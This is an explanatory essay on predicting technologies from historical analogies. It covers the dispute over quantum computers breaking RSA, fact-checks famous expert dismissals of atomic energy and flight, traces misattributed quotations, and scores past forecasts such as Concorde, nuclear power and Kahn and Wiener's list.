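# Predicting new technologies from old ones: what comparisons with past inventions, code-breaking and quantum computing can show

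## What does it mean to predict a technology from an earlier one?

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict whether a new technology will work, when it will arrive and what will follow from it. Forecasters often take an earlier case, such as the aeroplane or the atomic bomb, and use its history to draw a conclusion about a target, a technology that does not exist yet or does not yet do what its builders want. Investors, governments and engineers all reason this way, but they often leave most of the argument unstated, as when they remark only that people once laughed at the Wright brothers.

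A current dispute about quantum computers shows what such predictions can leave out. These machines use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor devised Shor's algorithm, which would let a large, reliable quantum computer break RSA, an encryption system used across the internet. It would do this by factoring, which means splitting a number into primes, as 15 splits into 3 and 5. *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) objects that the internet still uses RSA 32 years later, and that quantum engineers "have never factored a number larger than 15". The common version, RSA-2048, uses 617-digit numbers.

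People disagree about the exact record for quantum factoring. Recht leaves out a 2026 claim to have factored 21, because the group designed its circuit knowing the answer. *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks* (Schneier, 2025) gives a figure of 35, taken from *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* (Gutmann and Neuhaus, 2025). In that paper, two sceptics matched the published records with a computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog. All of these numbers are tiny, and *Demonstrating advantages of dynamic quantum circuits on a hybrid superconducting qubit-cavity processor* (2026) was still reporting the factoring of 15 in August 2026.

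Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has often heard this objection. In *Before we start on quantum*, he replied that it is like calling the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, hopelessly stalled in 1944 because it had not yet produced even a tiny nuclear explosion.

### RSA and the quantum computer

RSA dates from 1977 and is one of the most widely used systems of encryption, the scrambling that keeps passwords, bank transfers and emails private as they cross the internet. It works like a padlock that anyone can snap shut but only the owner can open. A bank publishes a very large number that anyone can use to lock a message to it, and unlocking the message takes the two secret primes that the bank multiplied to make that number. The same secret lets the bank sign a message so that others can check who sent it. RSA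 is safe only while nobody can factor the large number, which means working back to its primes. Present computers cannot do this, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), but nobody has proved that it must stay out of reach. In late November 2026 rumours spread that AI companies had found a fast way to factor, but the experts consulted for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The planned replacement for RSA is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and is intended to withstand attacks from quantum computers as well.

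An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a blend of the two. Reading out the qubits gives only one answer, chosen by chance, but for some problems programmers can arrange the steps so that wrong answers cancel out and the right one becomes more likely, as Naru News' *What is a quantum computer?* explains. This makes the machine faster at those problems, which include factoring but not most everyday computing. The main obstacle is that physical qubits, the actual pieces of hardware, often go wrong, so engineers want to combine many of them into one dependable logical qubit. The best processors have hundreds of physical qubits, according to Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits*, and as of November 2026 no machine could run a long calculation while correcting its own errors. When Recht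 writes that quantum computers do not exist, he means large, reliable ones; companies already rent out small machines that are unreliable.

### The parts of the argument

Aaronson's reply has four parts. The first is the earlier case, the Manhattan Project as it stood in 1944, and the second is the target, a quantum computer able to break RSA. The third is a feature the two share, that neither project can show its final result on a small scale. A nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount of material, and quantum computers will not factor numbers of any interest until error correction works. The fourth is the feature carried over from the old case to the new one. In 1944 the lack of an explosion did not mean a lack of progress, so the lack of impressive factoring need not mean it now. A critic would do best to challenge the shared feature, since the rest of the argument depends on it.

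The same earlier case can support different arguments. Aaronson has used the atomic bomb at least twice more. In *Quantum Computing*, he recalls that the Manhattan Project arrived at a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at around the same time, and suggests that several rival designs of quantum computer might likewise succeed together. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he recalls that the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would take and did not publish the answer. He wonders whether quantum researchers will soon fall silent in the same way. That worry depends on how scientists behave when their results become dangerous, and it would apply even if error correction had nothing in common with nuclear physics.

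The 1944 comparison can refute the general claim that a project without visible results must be stalled, because one sound counterexample is enough and the Manhattan Project is one. It would be poor evidence that quantum computers will break RSA, let alone soon, because Aaronson picked the Manhattan Project knowing that it had succeeded. He does not use it that way. When a reader asked about his conclusions, he answered that a break by 2030 was possible for all he knew: "I don't know and neither does anyone else."

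### Three common arguments

Most comparisons between old and new technologies serve one of three arguments, each of which has a serious version.

The argument from past dismissal starts from experts who called a technology impossible or remote when it was neither. Flight and atomic energy are the famous examples. Even an honest and competent specialist will lean towards "no", because they know in detail why the present methods fail and cannot know the methods that nobody has invented. Quantum computing was dismissed too. Zierler (2025) recounts in *Peter Shor on the genesis of Shor's algorithm* that many people in the early 1990s saw the field as an esoteric backwater because nobody had shown what such a machine would be good for, and then Shor did. On this argument, present doubts deserve little weight because doubts so often come from what the doubters cannot yet see.

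Promoters have a bad record too, and the argument from past hype is that their present promises therefore deserve little weight. In the past they promised technologies that came decades late or never came. Promoters usually want something from their audience, most often money, and risk little at the time by making promises. People also forget failed inventions but keep using successful ones, so promoters' record looks better than it was. Quantum promoters have ample motive, since investors put $12.6bn into quantum startups in 2025, six times as much as the year before, according to figures from the consultancy McKinsey in Hindustan Times' *Quantum computers promise mathematical superpowers*.

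The argument from present distance concerns the technology itself rather than what people have said about it. The claim is that we can learn little about when a capability will arrive from how far off it is today. Some goals require several things to work together, and there is no visible output until the last of them is in place. That last piece may come from an unrelated field. Evans, in *Not even wrong*, an essay on predicting technology, cites the inventor Hiram Maxim, who wrote that in the late 19th century he had solved everything about flight except the engine. Steam engines were too heavy for their power, and then the internal combustion engine came along. Measuring how far Maxim's machine could fly would not have shown that a suitable engine was coming. The argument doesn't support optimists either, since it gives no reason to think that a distant capability will arrive soon.

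Without other evidence, past cases of wrongful dismissal and past cases of hype cancel each other out as arguments about a new technology. Almost any technology worth arguing about has both doubters and promoters. In quantum computing, Recht is a doubter and the startups are promoters. Past dismissals are a reason to discount Recht and past hype is a reason to discount the startups, so someone who accepts both arguments is no closer to a prediction. Evans calls the two arguments "equal and opposite fallacies" and holds that neither has any predictive value.

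That is slightly too strong. Suppose experts dismissed sixty of a hundred proposed technologies, and six of those sixty arrived anyway, as did twenty of the other forty. An expert's dismissal would then be a good sign of failure, since one in ten of the dismissed technologies arrived, compared with one in two of the rest. A writer could still fill a chapter with the six exceptions. To tell whether real experts and promoters are this informative, we would need rates like these rather than a list of stories.

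Evans advises asking for a theory of why a technology will improve. He compares two machines that both looked like toys. The Wright brothers' Flier could cover about 200 metres, and the Bell Rocket Belt, a jet pack, stayed up for 21 seconds. Nothing in principle stopped the Flier from getting better, and six years later Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel by aeroplane. The Rocket Belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so for a half-hour flight the wearer would have had to carry nearly two tonnes of it. Evans insists that this is not hindsight, because engineers could do this calculation in 1962, and he is surely right about the Rocket Belt. But his remark that the Flier had a "very clear and obvious path" ahead of it is easier to make now than in 1903.

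### Possibility, date, pace and effects

Asking whether a new technology will be like the atomic bomb can mean at least four things: whether it is possible at all, when it will arrive, whether progress will be sudden, or what effects it will have. A comparison that gives good evidence on one of these questions can be worthless for the others.

A technology can be predictable decades before it becomes useful, as handheld computers were. Evans mentions the Newton and the IBM Simon, early pocket devices that failed. At the time, anyone who trusted computer chips to keep improving could have concluded that such devices would be useful one day, but the sensible response was to work on something else for twenty years. Dates are hard to predict even from striking technical results. When researchers at Caltech cut an estimate of the physical qubits needed for code-breaking from millions to about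 25,000, Aaronson guessed that this might save a year, but added that one would have to subtract it from "a number of years that no one knows".

How suddenly a technology arrives is easy to confuse with how soon, but a sudden arrival can still be fifty years away. Aircraft improved gradually from the Flier to the airliners that made ocean liners obsolete, and most of the steps were useful. The atomic bomb had no useful intermediate stage. Aaronson's comparison with 1944 is mainly about pace: it gives a reason to think that quantum factoring could stay trivial for a long time and then quickly stop being trivial. It doesn't estimate when that would happen or establish that large quantum computers are possible, which depends on whether error correction keeps working as machines grow.

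The Hindustan Times article reports another of Aaronson's comparisons, which likens a quantum computer to the Space Shuttle. No car can reach orbit, but nobody would take the Shuttle on the school run, and he says a quantum computer has no advantage over an ordinary one for 90% of tasks. The comparison helps predict what effects a quantum computer would have, because it shows what the machine would be used for, but it doesn't help predict when anyone will build one. The effects also depend on what other people do in the meantime, since a quantum computer that can break RSA will do much less damage if everyone has already stopped using RSA.

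### Counting cases and measuring parts

A more careful forecaster counts past cases as well as comparing them. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. You could check this against the last twenty kitchens installed on the same street. Those twenty are the reference class, the group of past cases to which you assign the new one. If fifteen of them ran late, the base rate of lateness, meaning how often that outcome occurred in the class, is three in four. The builder's website gives a more favorable impression because it shows only satisfied customers. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the choice of cases depends on how they turned out, and it misleads even if every testimonial is true.

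Halfway through the job, the number of meals cooked in the new kitchen is zero and will stay there until the last week, but the owner can also ask how much of the wiring the electrician has finished. Finished wiring is a component measure, which means it tracks something the goal requires and can improve before anyone reaches the goal.

The two sides of the quantum dispute disagree about the reference class. Aaronson's post compares quantum computing with the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the GPT language models, all of which succeeded. A reader commenting on the post compared it with fusion power, human-level artificial intelligence and a cure for cancer, which in the reader's view have had decades of ups and downs and are still nowhere near their goals. The success rate is three out of three for Aaronson's examples and, so far, zero out of three for the reader's. Neither rate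 is worth much as a forecast, because both people chose their examples knowing how each had fared.

One way around this problem is to measure the components. In *Quantum Computing*, Aaronson bases his optimism mainly on the fidelity of two-qubit gates, which is how reliably a machine performs an elementary operation on a pair of qubits. Error correction helps only once that reliability is high enough. Maxim had a similar measure, an engine's power relative to its weight, and from it he could tell what was missing but not when somebody would supply it. The hardware requirement can also fall. In *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda changed his mind within a few months about how urgently the world must replace its encryption. One of his reasons was a Google paper that sharply lowered the estimated number of logical qubits and operations needed to break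 elliptic-curve cryptography, another widely used system. The lower estimate brought the goal closer even though nobody had factored a larger number.

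## Were famous inventions really dismissed just before they arrived?

People who argue that famous inventions were dismissed just before they arrived usually tell the same few stories about flight and atomic energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, told them in a 2017 essay to show that a technology can look decades away, even to the people building it, until shortly before it works. The philosopher Toby Ord told nearly the same ones in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to human survival, but he claims less. He accepts that a confident denial from an eminent scientist is a reason to doubt a technology, but he thinks such denials have been wrong too often for anyone to bet their life on one.

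In Ord's main text, the physicist Ernest Rutherford calls atomic energy "moonshine" one night in 1933, and Leo Szilard discovers the chain reaction the next morning. Enrico Fermi calls a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and is running one four years later. Wilbur Wright says flight is at least fifty years off, two years before he flies. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, checked these stories, mostly by comparing Ord's main text with his footnotes. He agreed with Ord's conclusion but thought the stories supported it less clearly than they seem to. The older sources support some of Aird's points and count against others.

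### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford was the leading nuclear physicist of his time. On 11 September 1933 he spoke in Leicester at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which was British scientists' main opportunity to reach the press. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his Cambridge laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and newspapers had promised boundless energy and an end to manual labour. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how people received the discovery, think irritation with such stories probably prompted the remark.

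"Moonshine" was a correct judgement of that machine, and he had a good technical reason for it. Each lithium nucleus that split released a great deal of energy, but only a tiny fraction of the protons hit a nucleus, so accelerating all the protons took far more energy than the hits released.

Sources differ on what Rutherford said. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he was talking about anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report *Nature* published five days after the meeting, leaves out that condition. It has him warning people who look for power in atomic transmutations that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". The Otago Daily Times in New Zealand, where Rutherford grew up, printed a still stronger version. Under the words "A theory exploded", its three-line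 cable *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had "proved" the hopes to be moonshine.

Leaving out the condition turns Rutherford's description of the state of the art into a prediction that nobody would ever succeed. He did make that wrong prediction elsewhere. The editors of Szilard's memoirs quote a passage from a 1939 biography of Rutherford in which he says that commercially useful control of atomic energy is something "we are not likely ever to be able to" achieve. That passage is better evidence of his mistake than the famous sentence.

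Other eminent physicists had been predicting the opposite for thirty years. Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity, described the earth in 1903 as a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator. In 1922 the chemist and physicist Francis Aston told the British Association that releasing atomic energy might be humanity's greatest achievement. The optimists did not know how atomic energy would be released either. Aston was thinking of turning hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, but no power station uses that process today. Badash and colleagues find it surprising that the discovery of fission still came as a shock after four decades of public discussion.

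### Szilard's chain reaction

Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring and was living in London. In *Reminiscences* (1968), transcribed from tapes he made late in life, Szilard recalls reading about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers and thinking it over as he walked through the city. He stopped for a red light at Southampton Row, and as he crossed the street he saw a way round the problem.

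Rutherford's objection applied to beams of charged particles, most of which miss the nuclei. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had identified only the year before, have no charge, so nuclei do not push them away. Szilard imagined an element whose nucleus would split when it absorbed one neutron, releasing two. Those two could split two more nuclei, releasing four neutrons, then eight, and so on. In a small lump most of the neutrons would escape through the surface, but a large enough lump would keep the reaction going without a beam.

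The story has become neater with retelling. Szilard said the walk happened around the time of the September meeting but didn't give a day. Ord concedes in a footnote that people dispute both the timing and how much of the puzzle Szilard had solved. Scientific American's *Leó Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* describes him as coming from Rutherford's lecture, which took place in another city.

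Most versions of the story also end when Szilard thinks of the chain reaction at a traffic light. At that point he knew of no element that would sustain one. He wrongly suspected beryllium because of an error in the published mass of helium. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret. He considered testing all 92 elements one by one but found the prospect boring, and he could interest hardly anyone in the work.

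On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard about it in January and cancelled his withdrawal. His letter is the best example I know of for the argument from past dismissal, but neither Ord nor Yudkowsky uses it.

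Szilard wanted the chain reaction to exist, had spent five years on it and had no audience to impress, yet he gave up in the same weeks that the missing fact was discovered.

Aird argued that the link between Rutherford and Szilard makes the story less surprising, because Rutherford's pessimism annoyed Szilard into looking for a discovery that was not otherwise about to happen. A commenter replied that this supports Ord. Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to prompt the discovery, so the episode shows more unpredictability than a coincidence would. The commenter added that if dismissals regularly prompted the discoveries they ruled out, expert forecasts would be worse than useless, because the most confident denials would point to the most likely surprises. Aird mostly agreed but doubted that this happens often enough to matter.

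The commenter was right, but only an idea arrived soon after Rutherford's speech in Leicester. The first working reactor came nine years later, in December 1942. A listener who concluded from the speech that atomic power was not coming in the next few years would have been correct.

### Fermi's ten per cent

By early 1939 physicists knew that uranium could split, but not whether splitting released the spare neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Szilard, by then in New York, feared that Germany would build a bomb, and he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to urge Fermi to keep the subject secret. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!"

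The two of them went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons and hence of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and compared it to a doctor telling him he had a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia.

The usual source for this private conversation is Szilard's recollection some twenty years later, published after both he and Fermi had died. The story has also changed in retelling. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a version from If Anyone Builds It that is part of the debate about AI, has Rabi ask Fermi whether chain reactions are "the real deal", as if consulting a higher authority. In Szilard's account, Rabi's message to Fermi was about secrecy, and Fermi had already thought of the chain reaction himself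 and discussed it at a meeting in Washington.

Fermi was also preparing an experiment to find out. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn ran their own at Columbia and detected neutrons from uranium in a single afternoon. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, they, Fermi and a French team all confirmed that month that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. So Fermi's estimate was out of date within weeks. Ord leaves this out when he contrasts the 1939 remark with the reactor four years later, which makes it sound as though Fermi kept doubting until the reactor was nearly built.

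It is hard to say whether Fermi's 10% estimate for a chain reaction in uranium was a mistake, since things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Aird pointed out that we would need to see many of Fermi's predictions, chosen fairly, to know whether he was a bad forecaster or an unlikely event had happened. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky described Fermi as voicing 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. This is arithmetically equivalent, but it makes Fermi sound as if he had already settled the question, when he was setting up the experiment.

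Several commenters thought Aird was too lenient with Fermi. One argued that a sound estimate does not help the public if the expert describes it in words that suggest a much smaller chance. If everyone who privately believes in a ten per cent chance calls it "remote", listeners cannot tell a real danger from a fantasy. Aird answered that people can ask for a number, as Rabi did, though he accepted that experts often have reasons not to give one. The same commenter also objected that, whatever number Fermi chose, he thought a chain reaction was probably impossible because he did not yet have the facts that would settle the question. That seems right, though it concerns the difficulty of such forecasts, which Aird had never denied.

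### Flight

The source for Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" remark is his own 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Aird suggests three reasons this might not be a failed forecast. Wright could have made it up to improve the story, it could have become embellished in his memory over seven years, or he could have said it in frustration without meaning it as an estimate.

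Other recollections make frustration the most likely of these explanations. In a legal deposition in 1912, Wilbur said he had predicted that flight would not come within their lifetime. Orville's authorised biographer, Fred Kelly, wrote that Wilbur had said it would not come within a thousand years. The accounts differ on the length of time, but all place the remark at the end of the 1901 gliding season, when the brothers' new glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, measured small model wings and found that they could not rely on the published figures. They flew a much better glider in 1902 and a powered machine in December 1903.

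Wilbur made the remark to his brother, so it is not evidence that experts' public statements are unreliable. If he remembered it correctly, it may show how discouraging a problem can feel to the person closest to solving it.

Ord writes that the list of eminent scientists who thought flight was impossible or decades away is so familiar that it is a cliché, but he names none of them. Yudkowsky linked to a list of unsourced quotations. Aird looked up the first and last entries. The first seemed genuine, but for the last he found only other pages repeating it as an inspirational quote. Two famous scientists did leave texts of their own.

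In October 1903 Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers in America, published "The Outlook for the Flying Machine" in *The Independent*, a New York magazine. Two weeks earlier a machine built by Samuel Langley had fallen into the Potomac, and eight weeks later the Wrights flew. Newcomb's main argument was that flight gets harder as size increases. If you double every dimension of a flying machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. Each square metre of wing then has to carry twice the load, so a machine large enough for a man is at a disadvantage compared with a bird.

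The geometry is correct, but it does not rule out aeroplanes. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so a machine with twice the load on each square metre can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast, given a strong enough engine. Newcomb knew that speed would hold the machine up, but objected that it could never stop without falling, although glider pilots had been landing safely, most of the time, for more than ten years.

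Like Rutherford, Newcomb attached a condition to his doubts. He allowed that the twentieth century might discover forces that would carry people between continents, and doubted only that steel, cloth and wire could do it with steam or electricity. Rutherford was right that the methods of 1933 could not produce useful atomic energy, but Newcomb's condition does not excuse his mistake, because the Wrights flew with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which anyone could buy in 1903.

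Lord Kelvin, the most celebrated British physicist of his day, gave less of an argument. In December 1896 he declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. In 1902 he told an American newspaper that neither balloons nor aeroplanes would be a practical success. Most lists quote him as saying "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", usually dated 1895. That quotation has no known original, though it is a fair summary of his opinion.

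Kelvin could be stubborn about experimental results as well as future inventions. According to *Atomic Transmutation*, by 1907 he had stopped accepting the evidence that radioactive elements change into other elements. The physicist Oliver Lodge suggested in *The Times* that Kelvin would change his mind if he read the evidence. Kelvin replied that he had read Rutherford's book and remained unconvinced.

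### Quotations that nobody can find

Some of the most popular dismissals can't be traced to anyone. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers, but nobody has found a record of him saying it. IBM says people misunderstood his son, Thomas Watson Jr., who told shareholders in 1953 that the company had expected orders for five of its new machines and received orders for eighteen. If that is right, the story began with a company that underestimated demand for one product and found out almost at once.

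In "A Patently False Patent Myth" (1989), the librarian Samuel Sass found no evidence for the story that Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office, declared in 1899 that everything that could be invented had been invented. Duell's report for that year described how fast the number of patents was growing, and a few years later he predicted that the new century would make all earlier inventions look insignificant. The story may come from an 1843 report to Congress, in which an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, remarked that the pace of progress seemed to foretell a time when human improvement must end. He was emphasising how quickly things were improving. The wording attributed to Duell appeared as a joke in the British humour magazine *Punch* in 1899.

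The third is an 1876 internal memo in which the telegraph company Western Union rejects the telephone as having too many shortcomings to be a serious means of communication. Phil Lapsley, who writes on the history of the telephone network, searched for the memo but found no original, as he reports in "The Greatest 'Bad Business Decision' Quotation That Never Was" (2011). There may still be a real decision behind the story, since Bell's assistant later recalled that Western Union had turned down a chance to buy the telephone patents for $100,000. If so, the company soon changed course. By the end of 1877 it had started its own telephone business with equipment designed by Thomas Edison and Elisha Gray.

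The made-up quotations are a useful warning about stories of experts dismissing inventions. They are short and absolute, and they are attributed to someone whose job was to know better. Rutherford's and Newcomb's actual statements were longer and included their assumptions. People dropped those assumptions first when they repeated the statements.

### Why the forecasts failed

Newcomb's mistake was in the physics. His scaling argument could not support his conclusion about flight, and a careful reader could have objected at the time. There was also evidence against his conclusion, since Langley had flown unmanned steam-powered models for about a kilometre in 1896.

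Szilard's letter to the Admiralty was a different kind of error, because he could not have worked out from the known facts that uranium splits. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, looked for cases like this. A case qualifies if, given only what people knew at the time, the argument that the technology was possible would have been weaker than the argument that it was not. He thought Fermi's ten per cent might qualify. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction, so the reaction depends on the small remainder of uranium-235. Plutonium offers a second route to a bomb, but making it in quantity takes a reactor, which also needs uranium-235. If natural uranium contained much less of that isotope, nuclear weapons might have been almost impossible to build. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not see why the right figure would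 be ten per cent rather than two or fifty.

The only other example he could think of was Kelvin's calculation that the Sun was some tens of millions of years old. The work was careful but left out nuclear energy, which nobody knew about. Even then, he noted, geologists had some evidence against Kelvin's figure. A commenter offered graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Physicists had sound theoretical reasons to expect flat crystals to be unstable, but in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated one. Another commenter replied that the theory was right about free-floating sheets, and that the pessimists had just forgotten that you could put the sheet on a backing. On close inspection, it is often unclear whether people lacked a fact or failed to think of something.

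Yudkowsky's two uses of Fermi are compatible, because an estimate can be as good as the evidence allows and still give hardly any warning. But if Fermi's estimate was sound, the failure in 1939 was mainly one of communication. Fermi answered the same question with "Nuts!" and "ten per cent" within days, and somebody who heard only "Nuts!" would have made very different plans from somebody who heard "ten per cent".

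The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford saw the potential for a weapon and deliberately played it down. Rutherford did say in 1916 that he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. But he also told an old friend in a private letter that he slept soundly, because if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago on such an ancient planet. He wrote the letter before the 1933 speech, so it doesn't settle what he believed by then, though he had no need to write it if he was protecting a secret. Ord thinks his own point holds either way, since the public could not trust the expert. Aird objects that if Rutherford was deliberately concealing his view, we can learn from his case only about subjects where experts have something to hide.

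Historians can document physicists concealing nuclear research by withholding it, which did not require anyone to say in public that a bomb was impossible. Szilard kept his patent secret, and in 1939 he tried to stop physicists from publishing the neutron results. According to OSTI, that effort largely collapsed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to cooperate. Wartime secrecy later succeeded in stopping publication.

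### What the checked record supports

Newcomb is the clearest case of an eminent scientist arguing in public against a technology just before it arrived. Kelvin's dismissals were also real, but he hardly argued for them, and his letter came seven years before the Wrights flew. Rutherford's prediction held for the next few years, though it was wrong in the long run. Fermi gave a probability that may have been reasonable, and Wilbur Wright made a discouraging remark to his brother.

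These cases are enough to refute anyone who treats an expert's "impossible" as proof. We can learn little from them about how often experts are wrong, because people chose them knowing that the experts had turned out to be wrong. A commenter warned Aird that with enough ingenuity one can find an excuse for any failed prediction, and he accepted this. Still, the popular versions leave out the details a forecaster would most want to know. Rutherford and Newcomb both said which methods they had in mind, and it would have been useful to ask either of them what would happen if someone found another method.

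## How often do promised technologies come late or not at all?

Lists of failed promises are as selective as lists of wrongly dismissed technologies. Most lists of failed promises include supersonic airliners, cheap nuclear electricity and flying cars. Each disappointed people for a different reason, so these cases are worth examining before counting failures.

### Three disappointments

In the 1960s, American planners expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing put the 747's cockpit above the main deck so that airlines could turn the plane into a freighter once supersonic airliners took its passengers. Concorde, which Britain and France built together, entered service in January 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours.

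Concorde's engineers delivered what they had promised, but the aircraft did not make money. It burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747, and the price of oil had multiplied since the project began. The United States also banned civil aircraft from flying supersonically over land because of the sonic boom, which ruled out many of the best routes. Only the national airlines of Britain and France put Concorde into regular service, with fourteen aircraft between them, and they retired the last ones in 2003.

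The promise of nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter" comes from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. In September 1954 he told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Some defenders later suggested he was thinking of fusion, which his agency was then studying in secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, doubts this. When a television interviewer asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from reactors, he repeated the claim and compared electricity to water.

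Strauss predicted electricity without meters, not free electricity, since households could still be charged a flat fee. His hope was for the next generation, and people closer to the engineering did not share it. C. G. Suits, General Electric's head of research, had warned three years earlier that atomic power would be expensive.

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that the United States would have a thousand reactors by 2000. The country ended up with about a hundred, which supplied a fifth of its electricity. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times the original estimates. Safety rules changed during construction, interest rates rose, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. People still disagree about how much regulation was to blame. France went on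 to get most of its electricity from reactors, but customers there still pay according to how much they use.

Flying cars have worked since 1949, when the American inventor Moulton Taylor flew his Aerocar, a small car that could tow its own folded wings and tail. The US government certified it in 1956. A manufacturer offered to mass-produce it if Taylor could find 500 buyers, but he found about half that many and built only six cars. In 2009 the American company Terrafugia flew a car with folding wings and said it would deliver the first ones in 2011. It closed its American operation in 2021 without delivering any. The owner of such a vehicle needs a pilot's licence and usually an airfield, and anyone who has both can fly a better aeroplane and hire a better car after landing.

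The label "hyped and failed" is too broad to help a forecaster, because each case called for different evidence. Engineers could estimate Concorde's fuel use before it flew, but nobody could be sure what reactors would cost until utilities had built a number of them. For the Aerocar, a forecaster needed only a believable account of who would use it every week, not engineering data. Evans asks for such an account alongside any technical roadmap, because a machine can become cheap and good but still require people to change how they live.

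Other technologies do arrive, but later than predicted. According to *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, in Communications of the ACM, researchers at MIT predicted in the 1960s that "computer utilities", the forerunners of cloud computing, would be common by the 1980s. They were about 30 years too early. Another column in Communications of the ACM lists the video phone that AT&T showed at the 1964 World's Fair among the inventions that never caught on. AT&T's device failed, but video calls are now routine on phones and laptops that people bought for other reasons. Whether the video phone counts as late or failed therefore depends on how the forecaster worded the prediction.

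People can also dismiss a technology too soon. Evans suggested that the planned improvements to driverless cars might fall just short of making them work. Waymo has since begun selling driverless rides to the public in several American cities.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

A fairer test is to score every item on a list made in advance. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist and futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. They named a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

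Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds to rate a hundred forecasts independently. The scale ran from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true) through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

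The judges gave high ratings to "pervasive business use of computers" and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave some of the worst ratings to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no more than half were correct in any other field. He attributes this to steady improvement in computing that was already visible in 1967 and continued for decades.

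Even in computing, the direction of change was easier to forecast than its size. In 1968 the electronics company RCA predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. The country already had about 45 million by 1989. A forecast like "pervasive business use" gives no figure, so it can't be wrong in this way.

Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that one could find a responsible case that each item was very likely to happen by 2000, and that they accepted roughly 90 to 95% of those cases. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) argues that they therefore expected at least 90 of the hundred to happen. He points to a shorter list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or chances between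 about 17% and 83%. If they considered the hundred more likely than the 25, they must have given each of the hundred a chance above 83%. Muehlhauser also considers a gentler reading, in which they gave each innovation a chance of 65% to 90%, but they would still have been overconfident.

He is more careful about whether 45% is a good score. Nobody in 1967 asked other informed people to judge the same hundred items, so it is hard to know how obvious the successes were at the time. The judges also disagreed a great deal about vague items such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. And Kahn and Wiener wrote in their preface that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, though a list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read any other way. Another forecast in their book is easier to judge. They suspected that construction of fast-breeder reactors, which produce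 more nuclear fuel than they consume, would start in the mid-1970s and that such reactors would be widespread by the 1990s, but only a handful of large ones have ever run.

### Forecasts by the hundred

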